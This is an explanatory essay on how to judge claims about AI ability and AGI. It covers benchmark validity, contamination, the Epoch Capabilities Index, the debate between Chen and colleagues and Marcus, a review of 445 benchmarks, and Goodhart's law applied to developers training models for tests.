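# Hype and substance in claims about AI progress: how to judge whether a system can adapt

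## What a claim about AI ability says, and what it leaves open

A claim about AI ability is a statement that an AI system can do a certain kind of task, such as diagnosing an illness, repairing a program or handling a situation it has never encountered. Companies make these claims when they release products, researchers make them in papers, and the press repeats both. Most of these systems today are large language models, which learn to predict how a text continues by training on very large amounts of text. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The evidence for a claim is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems.

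A score alone establishes very little. If a model answers 184 of 200 questions correctly, the score measures its performance on those questions, on that occasion, with whatever software the testers had put around it. People usually want to know whether the model can do the work, and inferring that from the score takes a series of steps, most of which never appear in the headline.

### From a score to a useful system

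The first inference is from the system's test score to the skill of answering questions like those on the test. The second is from that skill to the broader ability in the test's name. The third is from that ability to general competence, meaning that the system can do well across many kinds of task, including kinds nobody prepared it for. The fourth is from general competence to the conclusion that the system will be useful to the people who buy it.

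In an invented example, a company announces that its model scored 92% on the licensing exam for pharmacists. Even if the company counted honestly, the score may not show that the model has the skill being tested, because of contamination, which is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. If the training text included study websites that post old papers with answers, the model may be reproducing those answers, and its score may drop when the exam board writes next year's paper.

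The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. A harness that looks up drug interactions in a database would raise the exam result, but the skill would then belong to the model and the database together. The effect can be large. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games without instructions, in which a system has to work out the rules by playing. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026) reports that the same OpenAI model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which discards its internal reasoning after every move, and 99.9% with one that keeps it.

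Suppose now that the pharmacy model does equally well on the new paper, with no database. It might still lack pharmaceutical judgement. An exam question puts all the relevant facts into one paragraph and offers a choice of answers. A pharmacist at the counter has to notice that a dose is safe only if the patient's kidneys work, and that nobody has asked about them. A model could answer the exam questions very well and still fail to ask. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that benchmarks raise this problem because they measure abstract things indirectly, and no definite metric for those things exists. The problem is common. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites a review that documents weaknesses of construct validity across 445 language-model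 benchmarks.

Even if the model has real pharmaceutical judgement, it may not be able to draw up a staff rota or make sense of a lease. That would take either separate training in each task or a good deal of transfer, which means using what was learned on one task to do better on another. Companies often respond to this doubt with more exams, in law, mathematics and programming. Reynolds uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show why the number of exams does not settle it. Every emerald examined so far fits the description "green", but it also fits "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if first examined before some future date and blue if first examined afterwards. Examining those emeralds therefore can't show which description is right for all emeralds. Similarly, a long record of passed exams fits both "generally capable" and "good at short questions in familiar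 formats with all the information supplied". These descriptions imply different results only on cases outside the exams, so somebody has to test such cases or vary the features that might explain the good scores.

A generally competent model may still be of no help to a pharmacy, for instance because a pharmacist has to check every answer and the checking takes as long as doing the work without the model. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term "predictive validity" for whether a score predicts performance in real use, and exam results do not establish it. Reynolds gives a real example from law. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations, meaning invented or false statements, based on how they had built the tools. Magesh and colleagues then tested the tools in a preregistered evaluation and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

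So each step can fail with all the earlier ones in place. Reynolds's own contribution concerns something less obvious, which is that two steps can each have good support and the pair still lack it. In his notation, where Warr(C) means that an inference C has enough support for its intended use,

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

Evidence can support C₁ and C₂ separately without supporting the inference that applies C₁ and then C₂. This usually happens because both use the same noun for different things. One study finds that a model on its own answers questions well about legal texts it is given. Another finds that lawyers write sound memos with a product built on that model. Both studies concern "legal reasoning", but the memos might be good because of the product's search function or the lawyers' own skill. In that case, the first study's result does not support the conclusion.

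If one step in the reasoning from an exam score to the claim that a product works fails, the score doesn't support the claim, but the claim may still be true. A pharmacy that runs the product on three hundred of its own prescriptions and counts the errors learns whether it works there, regardless of what the exam measured.

The further a claim reaches beyond the test, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish a criterion, which people can measure directly, from a construct, which they cannot. Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The claim that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook is about a criterion. This claim is fairly close to what the test measured, but it still needs checking because the olympiad officially keeps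 to school mathematics. The claim that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is about a construct that includes common sense and adaptability, and olympiad problems reveal little about these. Salaudeen and colleagues add that a score too weak to support the broader claim may still be good evidence for the narrower one. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers based on the same work, describes how people use GPQA, a respected test of science questions, to support inflated claims about reasoning. A better test would not fix this, because the problem is how people interpret the results.

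### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish ability from results using two terms that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. Competence is the knowledge that underlies a capacity, and performance is what someone does with that knowledge on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the gap with one student who passes a test by cheating and another who knows the subject but fails because of anxiety.

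Language models can also pass a test without the knowledge it is meant to measure. BERT, which Google released in 2018, did well on tests of inference, which involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes how researchers found that BERT was relying on rules of thumb. One was that a sentence follows whenever all its words occur in the sentence before it. By that rule, "the driver thanked the nurse" wrongly follows from "the nurse thanked the driver". The rule still earns a good score if the test contains few such pairs, so nobody notices the problem until someone writes them on purpose.

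Failure despite competence gets less attention. It is the main subject of *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020), which starts with infants who drop their toys as though they didn't know that things fall. Psychologists suspected that the infants dropped them because their hands were clumsy. When they showed infants a puppet show in which objects rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, apparently surprised. Firestone then turns to image-recognition networks that confidently label meaningless-looking patterns "crossword puzzle". Unlike people describing a picture, the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone put people under the same restriction, the people agreed with the machine's choice more often than chance would predict.

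Many obstacles could keep a language model from showing an ability on a test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the format of the question, how software splits text into units, and limits on how much text a model can take in. A model without instruction training may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required form but still assign the higher probability to the right continuation. Human participants also often get instructions and practice trials that the model does not.

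The distinction is easy to abuse, because an enthusiast can blame every failure on some obstacle and a sceptic can attribute every success to a trick. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* observes that researchers who study language models use the distinction almost entirely to discount successes. Researchers can avoid such abuse by identifying the suspected obstacle, removing it and testing again. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised with human families. Researchers taught him sign language because a chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unsuited to spoken English. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since he failed even with the obvious obstacle removed, it became much safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence.

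In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) adopt a definition from Harding and Sharadin that guards against both errors: a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and the success is no coincidence. Which conditions are appropriate depends on the purpose of the assessment. A scientist who wants to know what a model has learned may make the conditions as favourable as possible. The pharmacy needs the model to succeed under the pharmacy's own conditions, so a competence that appears only after an expert has reworded the question ten times is worth little there.

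### What "adaptable" may mean

A company that calls a system adaptable may mean any of three abilities, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The least demanding form of adaptation is doing well on unseen questions of a familiar kind. For example, a model that has passed a pharmacy exam also passes next year's, which has new patients and doses but the same sort of question. If the questions are really new, the model cannot be repeating remembered answers. The result is therefore useful, but the exam tests only whether the model can handle new details.

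Across-task adaptivity means applying a learned idea to new problems, and changing behaviour when a problem's structure changes. One example is a model that has learned that a drug builds up in the blood when the kidneys clear it slowly, and uses the same idea to work out how a pollutant builds up in a pond. Another is a model that drops an old routine because a regulator has reversed the order of two safety checks and the routine now gives the wrong result.

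Within-task adaptivity means revising a plan or hypothesis during a task when new evidence contradicts it. For example, a model might be partway through a patient's medication plan when a blood test rules out the main drug. The model may rebuild the plan, or it may note the result and carry on as before. An ordinary exam can't show which it would do, because no new information arrives after the question. A model might be good at applying ideas from one problem to another when it has all the information at the start, but still stick to its first guess during a long task when new evidence contradicts it.

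### What "AGI" refers to

The broadest claim about AI ability is that a system is an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also mentions that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier. Business Standard notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

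AGI has several competing definitions. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) objects that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means, and lists several alternatives. Surveys of experts often ask instead about machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a psychological theory of human intelligence to divide intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and adapt psychologists' tests to each.

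Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found that researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. On his account, AGI arrived years ago, because the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first, a standard today's models don't meet. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no definite reference point, because people differ too much in schooling, tools and ability.

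In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes how people largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. More evidence about what a system can do will not end a disagreement like this. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the present confusion to people using different definitions without saying so.

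A claim about AGI can be tested only once its author says which definition they mean. Testing it under the Charter's definition would require a list of occupations, a measure of what people in them produce, and trials in which nobody directs the system. A score on puzzle games is barely relevant to that, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said a near-perfect result does not prove AGI. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues would require results in all ten domains and, if someone adds them up, a decision on whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Bach's definition would require a measure of how much a system had to read before it could do what it does.

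Even people who agree on their terms draw different conclusions from the steady rise in benchmark scores. Some hold that scores rising together across many different tests reflect an increasingly general ability. Others hold that high scores show little more than success on the kinds of task developers have prepared their systems for. A third view, drawn from AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, is that evaluators should measure how much experience and help a system needs before it can do something new.

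## The case that rising scores show general ability

People who take rising scores as evidence of general ability point out that when a new model does better at mathematics, it usually does better at programming, science questions and visual puzzles too, although these tests have little content in common. If developers had found a separate trick for each test, it would be odd for the same models to have all the tricks. A general ability that helps with every test would explain the pattern more simply.

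### One number behind many scores

The most developed version of this argument uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model from its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, because both aim to measure a broad capability rather than a particular skill. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) sets out the method, which addresses the problem that a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common. Once the best models score near 100% on a benchmark, it no longer separates them, and few people run old models on the harder benchmarks that replace it.

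Ho and colleagues give each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises around that point, and it is steep when the questions are all about equally hard.

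Ho and colleagues put the capability of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at 1.77, and that of GPT-5, from 2025, at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2.2 and slope 4, the calculation for GPT-4o is 4 × (1.77 − 2.2) = −1.72, which the curve turns into a score of about 15%. For GPT-5 it is 4 × (2.65 − 2.2) = 1.8, or about 86%. On a harder benchmark, with difficulty 3 and the same slope, the two models would score about 1% and 20%. All four scores can be calculated with only one capability number per model. A model's real scores also differ between easier and harder benchmarks. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini, at medium effort, an index value of about 142. The model scored 78% on a mock version of an American school mathematics contest but 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

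Ho and colleagues worked backwards from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They used no release dates or opinions about which tests are hard. If one model took tests A and B, and another took B and C, the shared test B lets all three go on one scale. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the published scale to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

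Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model's ability, though they say this isn't strictly true. The assumption can be judged by how well the number predicts scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for 81% of the variation on average. A more demanding test uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from the capability number to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both figures, then tested it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation. For the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median was 62%. The combined number therefore predicts a different kind of measurement better than a typical benchmark does, which is what we would expect if the benchmarks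 measure something in common.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's figures, has Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. At 14 points a year, the eight-point gain from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2 would take about seven months, but it took about two. Some of that jump may not be real, because Epoch recalculates every score as it adds models, and the 90% interval around a recent leader, Claude Fable 5, is more than six points wide. However, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence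 Index* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 also ranks first on a separate composite index.

Globaia concludes from its chart that AI capability is accelerating faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. The index can't support that conclusion, because its units are arbitrary and nobody has an equivalent score for electricity.

Models from 2023 and 2026 differ in size, training data and nearly everything else, so most scores will rise together across those years whether or not one ability lies behind them. Similarly, shoe size predicts spelling very well among schoolchildren aged five to fifteen, because older children have bigger feet and have spent longer at school. Comparing models of about the same age removes much of this effect, and the single number then summarises their scores less well. Epoch also calculates the index from one domain at a time. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra reaches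 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Astra's six-point gap between the two domains is equivalent to about five months of progress, and is larger than the two-point gap between the models' overall scores. The overall ranking would mislead someone choosing between these models for programming.

### The standard people apply to each other

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by philosophical argument rather than statistics in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. They assume that people have general intelligence and ask what evidence persuades anyone of it. No single test is decisive. People judge one another by what they can do, and some performances are stronger evidence than others.

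Johnson, in the University of California's account of the commentary, describes three tiers of such evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at an olympiad or solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, along with competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Hardly anyone reaches the third tier, so it would be unfair to demand it of a machine, and Chen and colleagues hold that the leading language models already meet the first two. For the first, they cite a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. For the second, they cite gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, problems from PhD exams and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.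 Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist.

Anyone who rejects the argument needs to say what more they require, and whether an ordinary person has it. A critic who asks for originality, for example, has to account for the fact that most people never prove a new theorem. Chen and colleagues are impatient with hypotheses that "retreat before each new success", meaning those that keep predicting failure just beyond whatever a system has most recently managed.

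The argument seems weaker on whether the same performance is equally good evidence about a person and a model. A teenager who wins an olympiad medal could probably also learn to keep a shop's accounts, because in people these abilities tend to go together. That can't be assumed of a model, which has trained on far more mathematics than a teenager could read, so the same medal is weaker evidence that the model could keep the accounts. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by citing results from many fields instead of inferring breadth from one. But a model could produce nearly all of those results and still be poor at within-task adaptivity.

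### Tests that fell sooner than expected

François Chollet, a prominent sceptic, designed the first ARC-AGI benchmark to resist systems that rely on memorised patterns. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers, reports that an OpenAI model then scored 75.7% on it, against 64.2% for people. Chollet responded, "I need to switch my worldview about what AI can do". R&D World reports that every frontier system the benchmark's makers tested at the launch of its successor, ARC-AGI-3, scored below 1%. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

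Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose about as fast. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it in early 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that June, scored 88%. The 88% was on a second version of the problem set, so the revision may explain part of the difference, though hardly most of it.

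The logistic curve helps to explain why such tests seem too hard for models until shortly before models score well on them. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models was rising by about 0.55 units a year. On the invented benchmark with difficulty 3 and slope 4, a model that starts at 1.55 and improves at that rate would score 0.3%, 3%, 20%, 69% and 95% in successive years. Capability rises by the same amount each year, but the first two scores are close to zero. An observer who looked only at this benchmark in the second year would reasonably call it out of reach. Ho and colleagues add that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks because so few models have yet scored well on them.

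Extrapolating from capability works better than extrapolating from single scores, but it can also underestimate progress. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models up to September 2024, and its forecast for the following year was slightly too low, probably because reasoning models arrived just then. According to Epoch AI, the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Such a change is hard to establish from data like these. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. But time horizons show a similar acceleration in 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely.

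This record is a good reason to distrust predictions that AI will not manage a task when they are based only on a score near zero. It is weaker evidence of general ability, because developers have a strong incentive to prepare their models for a benchmark once it becomes famous, and that preparation would raise the score even if nothing else improved.

### Why flawed benchmarks still drove progress

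The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts that benchmarks have serious faults but credits them with much of the field's progress, calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) introduces an interview with him by describing two times a benchmark redirected research. In 1987, the first speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the American military's research agency, showed that the most advanced AI methods could not beat supposedly "dumb" statistical ones. The disappointment contributed to a long decline in funding. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network easily beat its rivals at sorting the photographs in a benchmark called ImageNet, and many researchers turned to neural networks.

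Each test only had to rank the methods correctly, whether or not it measured understanding of speech or images. A test with many faults can still do that, as long as the faults affect all the methods about equally. Rankings also seem to hold up better than scores. When researchers retested ImageNet models on new photographs, accuracy fell but the order stayed largely the same.

If that is right, it helps some of the arguments for general ability more than others. A benchmark can rank models correctly and still make them all look more expert than they are. The Epoch index compares models with each other, so it can still be reliable when a fault raises or lowers every model's score. Chen and colleagues compare models with a human standard, so their argument requires the scores themselves to be accurate.

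### Practice in every domain at once

The main objection to the common-factor argument is that something other than general ability could cause the correlation between scores. Suppose every developer pays experts to write practice problems in mathematics, programming, law and biology, and buys more of all four each year. Even if practice in one subject did nothing for the others, scores in all four would rise together because spending on all four does, and Ho and colleagues' method would still find one number that predicts them well.

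Some evidence suggests that scores rise at least partly because developers train models for particular kinds of task. Epoch AI concedes that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which leads its index to overrate their models. It also notes that scores began rising faster in 2024, roughly when developers were making more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Scores also reflect developers' priorities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. They cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which a second factor, called "Claudiness", stood for strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. However, these are departures from a strong common pattern,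 and they do not show that practice produced the pattern itself.

The index cannot settle whether rising scores show general ability, because it estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. If every model does badly on a benchmark for lack of practice, the formula counts that benchmark as difficult. People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3 when the models were scoring below 1%, but the formula doesn't use human results.

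Testing models in a domain for which no developer has prepared them would separate the two explanations. If a general ability drives the scores, models with a higher index value should also do better in that domain, and the best score there should rise with the index. If practice drives them, scores in that domain should stay roughly flat until developers begin to train for it. A developer could run a more controlled test by giving one copy of a model extra training in mathematics alone and comparing it with the original in the unpractised domain.

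The available results only approximate this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether systems learn from experience, and reported that they struggle to do so. By then the best index score had risen about twelve points in less than a year, yet this ability was still weak. Robot control results seem to fit the general-ability view better. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, GPT-6 Astra 29.8% and Fable 5.1 27.6%. The three models rank in the same order on the index.

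In an announcement that thezvi quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 improved even on robot tasks "on which it has never explicitly been trained". That doesn't rule out training on other robot tasks. A model that has practised stacking blocks and can then unscrew a bottle cap has shown transfer, but only within robotics, which is consistent with the objection. Testing the common factor would require Anthropic to disclose how much robot data of any kind went into Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If the amount was negligible for both, the jump from 27.6% to 64.9% would be hard to explain by practice.

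## The case that high scores show narrow success

Sceptics generally accept that benchmark scores are rising, but they argue that a high score shows little more than success on the kind of task in the test. They point to how benchmarks work, how developers use them, and ordinary things that high-scoring systems still can't do.

### Marcus's reply to Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence by the standards people apply to each other. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied there with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, published a longer version, which makes roughly this argument:

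1. General intelligence means flexible and reliable competence across many environments, including new ones.
2. A benchmark tests a narrow skill under controlled conditions and leaves out the context of real work.
3. Developers can raise a score by preparing a model for the test.
4. High scores, even on many benchmarks, therefore do not entail general intelligence.
5. Outside the tests, current systems are brittle and depend on people to set up, check and correct their work.
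6. The claim that general intelligence has arrived therefore lacks support.

The definition comes from early work in the field, including a 2007 paper in which Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Marcus and his co-authors accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering this standard. But people may not meet the original standard either, so a model could fail it and still match a person. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues point out that Legg and Hutter meant every environment a computer could simulate and called human intelligence "far too limited".

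Marcus and his co-authors are right that a high score does not entail wider ability, because a program with a stored answer to every question on a test would score 100% and be able to do nothing else. They also give real examples. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges. In a study of medical AI by Gu and colleagues, models kept giving correct answers after the researchers removed key inputs, so their correct answers do not show that they were using those inputs.

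Chen and colleagues treat high scores as evidence of general intelligence and never claimed that scores entail it. Good evidence rarely entails its conclusion. Marcus and his co-authors argue that because scores do not entail general intelligence, they are not sufficient evidence for it, but that second claim needs separate support.

They also concede that general intelligence would presumably entail strong benchmark performance. This concession has a consequence they don't mention. Let G stand for "the model has general intelligence" and S for "the model scores highly". Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

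P(G | S) = P(S | G) × P(G) / P(S).

If G entails S, then P(S | G) is 1, and the formula reduces to P(G) / P(S). That is higher than P(G) unless a high score was already certain, so a high score is at least some evidence of general intelligence.

How much evidence a high score provides depends on how often a narrow system would do equally well. If someone starts out 20% confident that a model has general intelligence, and a narrow but well-prepared system would get the same score 80% of the time, the result should raise that confidence only to about 24%. If a narrow system would get that score 10% of the time, confidence should rise to about 71%. More tests add little if developers have prepared the model for all of them. The sceptical case therefore depends much more on the claim that developers prepared the model for the tests than on the point that a high score doesn't entail general intelligence.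 Experiments with fresh and altered questions can check the claim about preparation directly.

Marcus and his co-authors also argue that quite different processes can produce the same behaviour. In 1964 psychologists reported training pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but this is little evidence that they could reason flexibly. Chen and colleagues can accept this, because they do not require a machine to think as people do. On their view, a different process matters only if it produces worse results somewhere. Loru and colleagues found such a case when they compared how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models still gave confident ratings. A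 test that gave credit for justified doubt would detect this difference.

The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. Marcus and his co-authors claim that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but the studies they cite are from 2023 and predate GPT-4.5, one of the models in Chen and colleagues' case. They also cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is a forecast, and productivity depends on how firms use a system as well as on what it can do.

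### A review of 445 benchmarks

The claim that benchmarks measure less than their names suggest has better support, mainly from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review Reynolds cites. It covered 445 language-model benchmarks and used 29 expert reviewers.

The experts started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" reduced these to 2,189. To be included, a paper had to test what language models can do, report results, use only text or images, and introduce a new or substantially changed benchmark. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, applied the first three criteria, which left 522 papers. The experts then checked those by hand and kept 445.

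For each paper, an expert in the area answered a fixed list of questions about the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure, the tasks, the scoring, and the claims its makers drew from the results. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ability is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and a model scores only if its answer matches the correct one exactly. To check consistency, the team had 46 randomly chosen papers reviewed twice. Agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, so the percentages in the review are approximate.

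Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers define what they measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% are contested, so only about four papers in ten have an uncontested definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. Of the papers, 53.4% offer any evidence that the benchmark measures the intended ability, and 32.4% compare models with people.

Only 16.0% use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. This matters because many announcements rest on small differences. If a model gets 80% on a 200-question test, the 95% margin of error is about five and a half points either way, so the lead of a rival that gets 84% could easily be luck.

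Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the ability precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure only that ability. If the test demands answers in a strict format, check separately whether models can produce the format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range. Questions from a contest that bans calculators have numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so they can't predict how a model handles larger ones.
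4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and keeping some questions unpublished.
6. Use statistics to compare models, and report the number of questions and the uncertainty of each score.
7. Analyse the errors to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some unrelated reason.
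8. Justify construct validity by explaining how the tasks and the scoring support a claim about the ability.

They apply this list to GSM8K, for example, and judge the benchmark a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more doubtful that the results measure logical reasoning in general.

The review supports the sceptics' view that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what a high score means. It doesn't show that models lack the abilities being tested, because some flaws lower scores. For instance, 21.1% of the benchmarks require structured answers, and a correct answer in the wrong format may be marked wrong. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and everything published after 2024, including ARC-AGI-3.

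### Goodhart's law

Even a benchmark that follows all eight recommendations may become less informative once developers start competing on it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down when authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) apply the law to AI benchmarks in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

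In a simple version, a model's score S is the sum of its ability A and its preparation for that particular test, P:

S = A + P.

While nobody cares about the test, P is small for every model, and differences in S mostly reflect differences in A. Once a high score attracts customers and investors, developers have a reason to increase whichever of A and P is easier to raise. This is often P, especially if the questions are public, because developers can then see the format and topics and write thousands of similar problems. Keeping the questions secret guards against contamination, but developers can still practise the format.

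Researchers can end up fitting their methods to a benchmark without being dishonest. Bean and colleagues note that researchers who spend years trying to improve on a popular benchmark will gradually settle on techniques that suit it. A team that tries twenty training methods and keeps the one with the best score has partly selected for the test, even if the training data included none of the test questions.

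Selective reporting can raise scores without any preparation. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. According to Landgrebe and Smith, Singh and colleagues found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good, but chance typically moves each one's rating up or down by about 10 points (the standard deviation), the highest rating will be about 15 points above the true level on average.

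Goodhart's law predicts that the link between score and ability will weaken, but not by how much. Practice for a mathematics test may also teach a model some mathematics, in which case its ability rises along with its score. Landgrebe and Smith believe that AGI is mathematically impossible, yet even they concede that a compromised benchmark doesn't show that the ability is absent.

Their argument for impossibility starts from a fact about machine learning. A test with n questions gives a model's average error,

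R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to question i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how wrong the model was. Developers use this average to estimate the error on future tasks. The estimate is sound only if those tasks come from the same distribution as the test questions, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up equally often. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life constantly produces situations unlike those before, so no amount of training data can represent it. If they are right, a high score never guarantees success in new situations. A system could still succeed there without a guarantee, as they believe people do, and the way to find out is to test it on tasks that have changed.

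### The argument from uneven abilities

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026) reports that the Lean community is fully confident in it. Marcus and his co-authors had discounted AI solutions to open problems partly because some of those problems were obscure rather than deep, an objection that does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

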